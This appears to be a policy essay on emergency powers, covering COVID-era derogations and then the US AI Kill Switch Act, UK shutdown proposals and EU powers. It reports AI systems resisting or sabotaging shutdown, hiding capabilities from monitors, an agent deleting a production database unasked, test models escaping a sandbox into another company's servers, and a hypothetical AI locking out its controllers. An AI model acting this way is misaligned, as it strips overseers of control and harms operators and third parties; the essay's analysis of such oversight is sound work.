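Few states used derogation, the formal procedure for suspending rights. Comstock (2026), in *Human rights treaty derogation and COVID-19*, counted about 20 derogations from the Covenant among 173 eligible states between January 2020 and February 2021. Ten European states had derogated from the Convention by 17 April 2020 (Strasbourg Observers, 2020). The Council of Europe said it was unprecedented for so many states to derogate for more or less the same reason.

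A state that does not derogate remains bound by every right in the treaty, but Strasbourg Observers warns that such a state may be hiding exceptional powers in ordinary law, where outsiders are less likely to notice them. A derogation at least produces a public list of what the state has suspended. Although the legal test for derogating concerns danger to a particular nation, Comstock's analysis found that worldwide deaths and statements by the World Health Organization predicted derogations, while the severity of a country's own outbreak generally did not.

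Hungary was not among the ten, but on 30 March 2020 its parliament let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree for as long as a "state of danger" lasted. Emergency decrees had previously lapsed after 15 days unless parliament extended them, but the new law approved extensions in advance and had no end date. People who spread falsehoods that hindered the response could go to prison for up to five years. Parliament could withdraw the powers, but Orbán's coalition held two-thirds of the seats.

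The Hungarian government gave up these powers in June 2020, sooner than many critics had expected. It declared another state of danger that November, and one over the war in Ukraine in May 2022. The 2020 law did not meet the Siracusa condition on duration, and parliament was a weak check because the government controlled it.

Israel's courts did more to restrain the government. In March 2020, ministers used emergency regulations to let the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, trace infected people's contacts through mobile phone data. On 26 April, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not continue the tracking without a statute, and parliament passed one in July. In March 2021, the court ordered the government to limit the tracking to people who did not cooperate with human contact tracers.

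By the time of that second ruling, the Shin Bet had been tracking people for most of a year, with disappointing results. Israel's state comptroller reported in 2020 that about 3.5% of the contacts the Shin Bet identified were infected, compared with about 24% of those found by human investigators. The figures may partly reflect differences between the cases each method handled, but they cast doubt on whether mass tracking was necessary. The government resumed the tracking for a few days in November 2021, when the Omicron variant appeared.

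Officials can easily find new uses for data collected in an emergency, as they did in Singapore. The country's TraceTogether app and tokens recorded which users had been near each other, and ministers promised that the data would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021, when almost 80% of residents had joined, the government told parliament that police could obtain the data under ordinary criminal procedure law. Police had already sought it in a murder investigation. After a public outcry, parliament limited police access to seven kinds of serious crime, including murder and terrorism, which was still more access than ministers had promised when people joined.

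Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 had better safeguards on paper. Parliament passed it in less than a week but gave most of its temporary powers a two-year limit. The Act also required the government to report every two months and let the House of Commons vote every six months on whether to keep the temporary powers. MPs, who had to accept or reject the powers as a block, renewed them by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021. Most of the remaining temporary powers expired on schedule in March 2022.

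The Act was not the main legal basis for England's lockdowns. Ministers relied on a public health law from 1984, and often brought new rules into force before Parliament had debated them. Police also misused the Act. The Crown Prosecution Service, which handles criminal cases in England and Wales, reviewed the first year's charges under the Act's powers over potentially infectious people and found that all of them were wrong. An expiry date does little to protect people from unlawful charges while a law is in force.

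### Did breaking the rules save lives?

The V-Dem Institute, a democracy research group at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, tracked pandemic measures in 144 countries from March to December 2020. It looked for seven kinds of violation: discrimination, suspension of absolute rights, abusive enforcement, a lack of time limits, restrictions on the legislature, official disinformation and restrictions on the media. It found major or moderate violations in 87 countries, about 60% of those it studied. Of these, 55 were autocracies and 32 were democracies, 9 with major violations and 23 with moderate ones. About two-thirds of countries restricted the media, and about a third had emergency measures without a time limit.

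V-Dem's researchers found no sign that countries with more violations had lower death rates. This is evidence against the claim that a government must break human rights standards to manage a crisis. But they did not count a strict lockdown as a violation if it had a legal basis and an end date, so the finding does not show that lockdowns failed. Some governments hid deaths, which was easier for those that restricted the media. If anything, that would make the worst violators look more successful than they were.

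During the pandemic, health officials needed millions of people to cooperate for months, and abuse can destroy the trust that cooperation requires. Stopping an AI system may instead depend on a few companies acting within hours, so abusive measures might do less damage to the response, though they would harm the people affected just as much.

### Three emergency measures under the Siracusa conditions

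Suppose criminals are using a stolen model to attack hospitals across the United States. Investigators have found some copies of the model but think there are more. The government considers taking over a cluster of 10,000 chips for 30 days to analyse the attack, cutting off the national network, or ordering every AI company to keep all its users' chat logs for a year.

| Condition | 30-day seizure of a cluster | National network cut-off | A year of everyone's chat logs |
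|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful | Passes with a valid priority order; doubtful if officials occupy the building | Fails for cables without a war or threat of war | Fails without a new law |
| Necessary | Passes if the government cannot rent enough chips in time | Fails if officials can isolate the affected machines | Passes for suspect accounts, fails for everyone else |
| Proportionate | Passes if essential customers keep their service | Fails | Fails |
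| Non-discriminatory | Passes if officials choose the cluster for technical reasons | Passes if it applies to everyone | Passes for storage, but searches could fail |
| Time-limited | Passes if it ends once the analysis is finished | Passes only with a short, fixed limit | Doubtful, since a year may outlast the emergency |
| Open to review | Passes if the owner and customers can quickly reach a judge | Probably fails in practice | Fails if users never learn of it |

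The seizure can pass every test, but 30 days should be the maximum, not the expected length. If engineers finish in 12 days, the government has no reason to keep the chips for the other 18. Harm to the cluster's customers matters as much as harm to its owner, who can claim compensation. If the cluster also hosts a newspaper and a hospital's records system, officials should keep those running on the remaining machines or choose another site. Choosing a cluster because its owner had criticised the president would fail the test, even if the chips were ideal.

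The network cut-off fails mainly because it would disconnect the hospitals that the government was trying to protect, and it might not stop the attack. It would also be hard to challenge, because people would struggle to reach lawyers, courts or journalists. The government's case would be stronger if the attack were about to kill many thousands of people and a short cut-off were the only thing that would stop it. Officials would need to prove all of that, and they would still need a law that allowed the cut-off.

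Keeping the chat logs would be the least disruptive of the three measures at first, because users would notice no change. But if one company had 100 million users and investigators were looking for 500 of them, only one in every 200,000 people whose conversations it kept would be a suspect. A better order would make companies preserve the logs of accounts that had contacted the attackers' servers, and require a warrant before anyone read them. If a law allowed it, companies could keep other recent logs for perhaps two weeks while investigators identified more accounts, and then delete the rest.

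## What would the AI Kill Switch Act allow, and should such powers be written in advance?

The Siracusa Principles allow an emergency measure only if a law already in force authorises it. The AI Kill Switch Act would be Congress's first law for shutting down dangerous AI models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. It would require the largest AI companies to keep a working way to stop their models, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to use it.

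The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website is a draft dated 13 July. The bill as introduced has the same thresholds, deadlines and penalties as the draft, according to *AI Kill Switch Act*, a summary by the legislation-tracking service PRIA.

### Which companies and models does it cover?

The bill applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of compute at US cloud prices. At $3 per chip-hour, that is about 33 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 139 days. The company must also offer the system to others, for example through a hosted service, and the company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

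These numbers are only a starting point. The secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days and then every year, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the department. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion article, objects that revenue and compute are poor measures of danger and that CISA would have far too much discretion. The first objection is fair, because a start-up's model could be as dangerous as a large company's. But numbers that only Congress could change would soon be worse, because cheaper chips and better training methods will bring the cost of dangerous abilities below $100 million. Some discretion is hard to avoid, so Congress could instead limit how far the secretary may widen the law.

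The revenue test also doesn't make clear which models count. A company must have earned the $500 million "from such technology" the year before. Claude Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the Commerce Department acted in June, so it had earned nothing in 2025. A judge would probably count revenue from a company's earlier models too, but a company with a new model could argue otherwise.

### The four kinds of incident

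The secretary could issue an order only after one of four things had happened:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down a model, or interference with one
- conduct by the model that its developer or operator did not intend, and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
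- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws.

The bill requires damage only for unintended conduct, and its thresholds are much lower than those for the most serious incidents under state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Its definition of loss of control is also broader than RAND's, which requires potentially catastrophic consequences. The definition includes, but is not limited to, a model that disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026), a newspaper article, describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April without asking.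 If a large company's model had been running that agent, the secretary could have called this a loss of control, although it was hardly a national emergency.

In another respect the list is too narrow. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the problems behind the June shutdown and to future models with "insufficient guardrails". But weak safeguards are not among the four incidents. Amazon's researchers had shown that a user could get past Fable's filters, but nobody had died, and the model had done what the researchers asked without hiding anything or pursuing a goal of its own. The researchers were also arguably carrying out a structured test. The secretary probably could not have used the bill against Fable on that evidence.

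### From the order to the audit

CISA's rules would require each company to be able to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The secretary would have to consider a graduated approach when writing the rules, in which a company might first slow the model, reduce its compute or disable one capability, and later suspend the model or shut it down. The company might also move essential services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

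Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but neither could veto it, and no judge would review it beforehand. The order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. Lieu describes this as restricting first and shutting down only when nothing less will do, but the text does not require the secretary to try milder measures or explain why they would fail. The secretary would also have to weigh the order only against the incident, not against the harm to people who depend on the model. The secretary must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but not when ordering a particular company to stop a model, even one that hospitals are using.

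After receiving an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of how the system has been running). This protects evidence and lets the company restart the model if the order was a mistake, though it leaves a copy that someone could steal. The company must also notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has obeyed the order. CISA then checks that it has, inspecting the site if necessary.

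| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Company reports an incident | 15 days after learning of it |
| Company asks the secretary to reconsider an order | 48 hours after the order |
| Secretary decides | 5 days after the request; silence counts as a refusal |
| Company asks the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order | 60 days after the order |
| Secretary reports to Congress | None |
| Order expires | None |

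The missing limits are a serious problem. A secretary could shut down a model in March and not tell Congress why until December. The order would stay in force until the secretary withdrew it or a court overturned it, even if the company had fixed the fault within a week.

The bill would also keep much of the process secret. It would exempt nonpublic information that companies submit from federal and state freedom-of-information laws, which makes sense for details of a flaw that attackers could still exploit. But the bill does not require the secretary to publish the order or even a summary of the reasons for it, so the public might learn of the order only from the company's notice to its users.

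A company that asked for reconsideration would have to obey the order while it waited. In a real emergency this is right, because otherwise a company could keep a dangerous model running just by filing a request. But the secretary who issued the order would also decide the request. The appeals court could suspend the order, though it has generally not let a party ask an agency to reconsider a decision and ask judges to review it at the same time. A company might therefore do better to skip the secretary and go straight to court.

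### What a refusal would cost

Under the bill, a company that defied an order from the secretary would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. If a company refused an order to stop its main model, asked for reconsideration at the 48-hour deadline and was turned down five days later, it could by then owe up to $140 million (7 × $20 million). The secretary could impose the penalty only after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and would have to consider factors such as the company's good faith and previous violations. For other breaches of the bill, the limit is $2 million a day.

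For the smallest company the bill covers, which makes $500 million a year from its models, the maximum penalty of $140 million is 28% of that revenue. Obeying for the week would cost it about $9.6 million in sales, so it has a strong financial reason to comply. A company that made $20 billion a year from its models would lose about $384 million in sales by obeying, more than twice the maximum penalty. Above about $7.3 billion a year, a week's lost sales would exceed the maximum penalty, and the penalty alone might not persuade a company to obey. This comparison is rough, because subscribers may keep paying during a short outage and the company would save on computing costs. The bill also lets the attorney general ask a federal court to enforce an order, and few companies would openly defy a judge.

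A company whose switch failed could have a further defence, because a violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a fault found in a routine check, but in an emergency it could excuse a company whose model kept running for four weeks because the off switch did not work. Congress could fix this by limiting the exception to defects that companies find before they receive an order.

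### Would it have covered the Hugging Face attack?

Lieu's office also cites the July attack on Hugging Face as a problem the bill addresses, but it is doubtful the bill would have applied. GPT-5.6 Sol probably meets the bill's cost and revenue tests. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties. The research prototype involved in the attack is therefore harder to include, because OpenAI had never offered it to anyone.

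It is also unclear whether the models were pursuing an unintended goal. Lieu himself writes that the model "was just trying to finish its homework". OpenAI wanted its models to do well on the test, and they did so by forbidden means. The government could reply that breaking out of a sandbox clearly escapes a safety restriction, which is close to one of the bill's examples of loss of control.

The testing exclusion is the biggest obstacle. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment, and the environment was no longer controlled once the models were inside another company's servers. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. OpenAI could argue that this phrase must include tests that lack some feature of red-teaming, such as a controlled environment, and that its evaluation was still running. The government's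 argument is more sensible, because people would not normally call a break-in at an uninvolved company a test, but a court could accept either argument.

CyberScoop complains that the exclusion leaves out the incidents that prompted lawmakers to act, but the draft is three days older than Hugging Face's first announcement, so its drafters probably did not have this attack in mind. Yet the sponsors kept the exclusion when they introduced the bill ten days later. The gap could matter again, because Lieu writes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their models got into outside systems during tests. Congress could close it by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects a computer or a person outside the test.

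Even with that change, the bill would not have stopped the attack. Hugging Face had shut the agents out before OpenAI's staff noticed the escape on 18 or 19 July. The 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen in early August, almost two weeks after OpenAI told the public.

### The switch as a target

The CyberScoop article mainly argues that a kill switch is a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers will try to use. As AI agents become part of banking, power grids and water systems, an attacker who controlled the switch could disrupt all of them. The article compares the bill with the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 and designed so that the government could read messages. A researcher found a serious flaw in the chip the next year.

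The article's comparison between the bill and the Clipper chip is weaker than it looks. The chip gave the government its own way into private messages, whereas the bill would leave the kill switch with the company. Companies already have such switches, and Anthropic used its own in June to turn off two models for everyone within hours. The chip's flaw also let users disable the government's access while still using the encryption. It did not let strangers read messages, although the article implies that it did. The better lesson from the Clipper chip is that the people or systems under a control may find a way around it.

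The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a scenario in which a rogue AI system attacks air traffic control and the power grid after changing the passwords on its own servers to lock out its human controllers. A switch on those servers would be useless. This is a good argument for putting the switch on separate equipment with separate passwords, but not for having no switch. The article recommends rigorous testing, security by design and resilience instead, but a company could do all three and still keep a switch.

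The switch could still be misused. A switch that can stop a widely used model in seconds is more attractive to an attacker than a slow process involving several engineers. Someone might steal an employee's credentials or send the company a forged government order. The bill allows CISA to require that two people approve a full shutdown and that companies confirm each order through a separate channel, but it does not oblige CISA to do so.

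Critics also worry that the bill would hurt American companies. Ibrahim (2026), in *'AI Kill Switch Act' won't stop rogue AI*, warns of serious harm to competition and security, and CyberScoop asks why a foreign government would buy AI agents that Washington can turn off. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch". However, foreign customers already learned in June that Washington can cut them off. A statute with clear conditions might reassure them more than an export rule that a department can reinterpret overnight, though the present bill gives foreign users no right to contest an order.

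### Emergencies as a route to power

A leader can also use an emergency to escape limits on their power. In June 1975, an Indian court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of breaking election law and cancelled her election to parliament. Thirteen days later, on her advice, the president declared an emergency, citing "internal disturbance". That night, officials cut the electricity to many of Delhi's newspaper presses. Over the next 21 months, the authorities detained more than 100,000 people without trial.

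The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. Emergencies may not have caused all of this difference, because leaders who already want to weaken democracy are more likely to declare them, and a severe crisis can do damage by itself. But the finding is a reason to be careful about who can declare an emergency and on what grounds.

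AI could make such a power grab easier. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note that people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials, who may refuse to cooperate. Sufficiently advanced AI could do much of their work. The report describes three dangers: AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems whose makers have built in secret loyalties, and a small group with exclusive access to the most powerful models. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) similarly argues that human limitations have so far constrained the growth of presidential power, and that AI would remove them.

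A shutdown power could give a president exclusive access to AI models. Suppose a president had several companies' models shut down, saying they had concealed their abilities, but kept another model running for his own staff. Journalists, opposition parties and state governments would lose their tools. The bill has few defences against this. The president can dismiss all three officials involved, the evidence of concealment could stay secret, and the order would have no end date. A court might intervene, but perhaps not before an election.

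The same report gives a reason for having the power, which is that company executives could also attempt a coup. If they had secretly made a model used by the armed forces loyal to themselves, the government would need to be able to stop it quickly. Without a law, a president would still have some power to act, as the June order showed. A narrow law could at least help judges recognise an abuse. In Justice Jackson's terms, presidential power would be at its "lowest ebb" if a president broke conditions set by Congress.

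India narrowed its emergency powers after Indira Gandhi lost office. A constitutional amendment in 1978 replaced "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion" and required the whole cabinet to request an emergency in writing. No Indian government has declared a national emergency since, though the memory of the 1975 emergency may have deterred them as much as the new wording. Congress could similarly narrow the AI Kill Switch Act by requiring evidence of imminent mass harm for every kind of incident. It could also require approval from someone the president cannot dismiss, such as a judge.

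### Emergency rule before any emergency

In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Cato Institute, 2026), Frazier argues that fear of catastrophic AI risks may normalise emergency powers before any emergency occurs. Officials might come to treat the possibility of disaster as sufficient reason to act, and because that possibility can never be ruled out, the justification would never expire.

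The June order is some evidence for this, since the government halted two models over a danger that had not yet harmed anyone. Three of the bill's four kinds of incident also require no harm. If CISA regularly received reports of agents that had disobeyed an instruction or hidden a mistake, the secretary would almost always have legal grounds for an order against someone.

The problem with Frazier's argument is that waiting for harm may be too late. An AI system is easiest to stop while it is running on a few known machines, before it has spread or attacked anyone. Passing a law in advance is also different from using it in advance, and a fire brigade's power to break down doors does not make people think that every house is on fire. The disagreement is about how much evidence officials should need before they act. A credible and imminent threat of mass harm is a better test than actual deaths,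 which would be too strict, or any unintended goal, which is far too loose. Officials could meet this test when a dangerous system had escaped but had not yet attacked.

In the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that it is still unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. H.R. 9917 clearly identifies the official who decides but is less precise about what an order could stop. For example, it mentions inference and user access but not training. Its definition of loss of control largely leaves the secretary to decide when to act.

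### Would a statute prevent improvisation?

Lieu's best argument is that governments will act in an emergency whether or not they have a suitable law. In June, he writes, Washington "had to improvise with a blunt trade instrument", with no defined thresholds and nothing between inaction and a global shutdown. That last point is a little exaggerated, because the order let Americans keep using the models and Lutnick later restored Mythos to selected organisations. Still, Lieu is right that an emergency is a bad time to invent a procedure. Anthropic had no formal hearing in June, but the bill would at least provide a route to court and a duty to inform Congress.

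The bill would not, however, stop the government from improvising. It does not make its procedure the only lawful way to shut down a model, so Commerce could still use export law whenever that was easier. The bill probably would not cover another jailbreak like the one in June, which would give Commerce good reason to use export law instead. Congress could add a clause making the new procedure exclusive, but such clauses have a mixed record. In 1978 Congress made the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the ordinary wiretap laws the exclusive means of domestic wiretapping, and President George W. Bush secretly bypassed them after 2001. An exclusivity clause would still help a company asking a judge to block an improvised order.

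In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed letting the government block an unsafe model before its release, with protection against favouritism. H.R. 9917 applies only after an incident, so Amodei's proposal would better fit a model like Fable, whose possible weakness could be found in testing. It would also restrict companies more often, because officials could stop products that had never harmed anyone.

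Favouritism is a danger under both approaches. If two companies' models had the same flaw, H.R. 9917 would not expressly require the secretary to treat them alike. A fair law would require the government to publish its criteria, apply the same tests to comparable models and give written reasons when the results differed. Amodei has an obvious interest here, since a large company can afford tests that might keep smaller rivals out of the market. But he was also asking for limits on his own company, and the dispute over the June order shows why a developer would want fair rules.

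The case for writing the power in advance is stronger than the case for the Act as written. Before an emergency, Congress can add an expiry date, early review by a judge and a narrower definition of loss of control. It would be much harder to insist on these limits just after a disaster.

### A legal switch and a working one

Colgan and colleagues complain that policy proposals settle who should stop a system but neglect how to do it. This is only partly true of H.R. 9917, which would require developers to be able to shut down their systems. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, who points out that no law guarantees developers can do this. The requirement would be useful even if the government never issued an order.

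The Act does not require companies to practise a shutdown. The inspections it describes come after an order, when it is too late to discover that the switch doesn't work. The timetable is also odd, because CISA's binding rules are due within 90 days but its voluntary standards for shutting down a model are not due until 180 days. Companies might have to build the switch before CISA publishes its advice on how it should work. Regulators would learn more from a yearly drill, in which a company stopped one service and timed how long it took, than from a written assurance.

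The switch would also stop only the copies that a covered company controls. The mid-sized firm in the Brown white paper's example would probably earn too little for the bill to apply. The bill wouldn't help against someone who had stolen a model, or someone running a model whose weights anyone can download. In these cases, the government would still have to rely on the warrants and court orders available now.

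### Where the bill stands

At the end of November 2026, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. PRIA lists 12 co-sponsors by 19 October, two of them Republicans. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress starts in January. His office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to keep a shutdown capability. Those voters would not necessarily support letting the government order a shutdown.

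The Senate may be a harder obstacle. In September, Senator Rand Paul blocked an AI kill switch bill from Senator John Kennedy, a fellow Republican, citing its risks and the need to understand AI regulation better (Bolt, 2026, *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*). The House is also considering the FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on frontier model oversight. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Lieu opposes letting federal rules limit what states may require, and Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors has since proposed keeping more protective state laws.

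If H.R. 9917 does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Lieu will have to reintroduce it. House Democrats, who will hold the majority in the new Congress, elected him caucus chair on 18 November, so he would then be in a better position to promote the bill.

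## What could Britain, the European Union and China order?

British ministers could use an existing general emergency law to close a data centre, though no government has ever used that law. The European Commission can make a developer take a model off the European market, and the Chinese government can restrict communications across whole regions. But many frontier models run on American servers, so British and European officials can often control only how people in their own countries use them.

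### Britain's unused emergency law

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the British government make emergency regulations, which can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can do. The Act replaced a 1920 law that governments had used 12 times, mostly during strikes.

An emergency is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in some part of the country, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Human welfare includes life, health, homes and property. It also includes supplies of money, food, water, energy and fuel, and communications, transport and health services. An AI agent that shut down hospitals or payment systems would qualify. Ministers would not have to decide whether a foreign power was behind it, whereas an American president would have to do so before closing cables.

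The monarch makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice, or a senior minister makes them alone if waiting would cause serious delay. Whoever makes them must be satisfied that the emergency has happened or is about to, that the need is urgent, and that existing law might be too slow or too weak. The regulations can requisition, confiscate or destroy property "with or without compensation". A minister could therefore take over a cluster of 10,000 chips without paying the owner, although human rights law would usually require some payment.

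The safeguards are strong for such a broad power:

- The regulations must be proportionate, and they cannot change the Human Rights Act or the emergency law itself.
- They cannot ban strikes, conscript anyone or create an offence with more than three months in prison.
- Judges can strike them down for violating human rights.
- They lapse seven days after ministers put them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. If Parliament is away for more than a few days, it must return.
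- They lapse after 30 days in any case, though the government can make new ones.

Governments have never used the emergency powers in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, partly because they are meant as a last resort. Ministers are supposed to use a more specific law if one will do. In March 2020 they argued that they had known about the coronavirus for too long to treat it as a sudden emergency, and that they had time to pass the Coronavirus Act. Some MPs wanted them to use the 2004 Act at least as a stopgap, because Parliament would have had to approve the rules within days. An AI incident that unfolded over a weekend would fit the 2004 Act much better than the pandemic did.

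### New clause 12

In June 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a shutdown power specifically for AI. He tabled it as new clause 12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services and extends them to data centres. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on AI, says in its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked with Sobel on the proposal. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, sponsored the clause.

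The text is in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It would let the government make regulations giving the secretary of state "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems that a data centre uses or deploys. The secretary would need reasonable grounds to believe three things: that someone or something had compromised an important network, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one with a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to

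- large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services,
- significant damage to the country's security, defence or intelligence capabilities, or
- severe, large-scale harm to human life.

This is a much better trigger than the "loss-of-control scenario" in the American AI Kill Switch Act, because a minister could not use it against an agent that had merely disobeyed an instruction. But the clause counts an AI system as "used or deployed" only if it is available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. This oddly excludes a criminal's private agent that attacks hospitals from rented servers, as well as a model that a company is still developing. Read literally, the clause would not help against superintelligent AI being developed on British soil, at least until the developer released the system and it compromised a network. Andrea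 Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, said it would help in that case, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

The secretary would have to report each shutdown order and the reasons for it to Parliament within seven days, and try to arrange a debate in each House soon afterwards. Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure channel to the government and hold regular emergency exercises. Breaking these rules would be a crime. If the secretary reasonably believed that an operator had broken them or was about to, officials could themselves close the premises or turn off the systems. This step-in power has fewer conditions than Australia's.

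If officials stepped in, an operator could ask the High Court to cancel or change the requirements and to order compensation. The clause mentions the High Court only for such cases, although Sobel told MPs that any operator who received a shutdown order would have this right immediately. An operator who obeyed an order would probably have to rely on ordinary judicial review, in which judges decide whether a decision was lawful and do not usually award damages. The clause would give customers no rights.

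The clause also sets no end date for a shutdown. A data centre could not reopen until its operator had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another, and the clause does not limit how long officials could spend checking that work. Under the 2004 Act, ministers would have to make new regulations after 30 days to keep a data centre shut. Parliament would be replacing that 30-day limit, its best existing safeguard, with a report and a debate.

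### The minister's answer

MPs debated the clause on 16 June, four days after the American order against Anthropic. According to the official record, Hansard (2026), Sobel argued that the cost would be small, since only a few data centres would need new equipment, and that one major AI incident could cost far more. He cited the 2004 Act as a precedent. Another Labour MP, Melanie Ward, said that Britain could not currently switch off a dangerous system. She was wrong about the law, because emergency regulations could order a shutdown, but she may be right in practice, since regulations drafted overnight cannot install a secure channel or train a data centre's staff. The exercises are therefore the most useful part of the clause.

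Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, did not accept Sobel's clause. He said the bill already let the secretary of state give directions to regulated companies when a compromised network, or the threat of one, created a risk to national security. A direction could, for example, require a company to "cease using and isolate an AI model". Sobel had already said he would not push the clause to a vote.

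Narayan's version is more precise. If a hospital's AI system started to behave dangerously, ministers could tell the hospital to disconnect it and leave the rest of the data centre running. A direction must also be necessary and proportionate. But telling victims to stop using a model does not stop an attacker who is using it. To stop the attacker, ministers would have to direct the data centre operator, and Narayan did not explain whether they could order a data centre to close.

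It is also unclear how much Parliament would learn about these directions. During the committee stage in February, the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer asked whether some part of Parliament could examine directions that ministers had redacted for security reasons, and the minister said yes. Two weeks later, Spencer raised the matter again in a point of order (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

### What the Lords did

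The shutdown power came up again in September, when Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed an amendment in the House of Lords that would let the government switch off dangerous AI systems and data centres, which he called a "vital safety net" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The bill was then in Grand Committee, where a single objection can block an amendment, so opposition peers use that stage mainly to press ministers for answers.

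UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) sets out the government's own plans to widen the bill. The amendments would let ministers direct an organisation to stop using, disable or remove goods or services from a particular supplier, anywhere in the world, if those goods or services created a risk to national security. Ministers could use this power to make the companies and public bodies that provide essential services drop an American model used all over Britain, without needing any power over its developer.

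Ministers would have to consult the customer and the supplier first where practicable, give reasons, and publish a summary. They could skip or limit any of these steps on national security grounds, and could order the customer to keep the direction secret. A direction would need a start date but not an end date.

Before giving such directions, ministers would have to make regulations specifying who could receive them. Both Houses would normally approve the regulations beforehand. In urgent cases the regulations could take effect at once, but would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them. Any break of more than four days by either House would not count towards the 28 days, so urgent regulations made just before a six-week summer break could last ten weeks without a vote (28 + 42 days). Under the 2004 Act, by contrast, Parliament would have to return from its break. Anything ministers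 had already done under the regulations would remain valid after they lapsed, which arguably includes directions already given.

Clement-Jones also proposed an appeal to the Upper Tribunal, a court that could reconsider the whole decision, not just whether it was lawful. The Lords' Constitution Committee had recommended this. Companies could appeal only against penalties and findings that they had disobeyed a direction, so a company that complied with a bad direction would still be limited to judicial review.

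Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled a further amendment on AI on 19 October, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that did not cooperate. She also objects that the government introduced it at the last substantive stage for amendments, with probably only one day for scrutiny.

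The complaint about timing is a good one, particularly as nothing suggests that an emergency forced the government to hurry. The objection to regulating foreign companies is weaker, because Britain has few large developers of its own and a law that covered only those would do little. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no general AI law then, so these figures are weak evidence of what inspections would do. They do suggest that developers might leave a small market if complying became too much trouble.

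### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026, seven weeks after the US government halted Fable. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can use its powers in stages:

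1. It can demand documents and other information from the developer.
2. It can evaluate the model itself, or hire independent experts to do so, if the information is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. It can ask for access to the model and even its source code.
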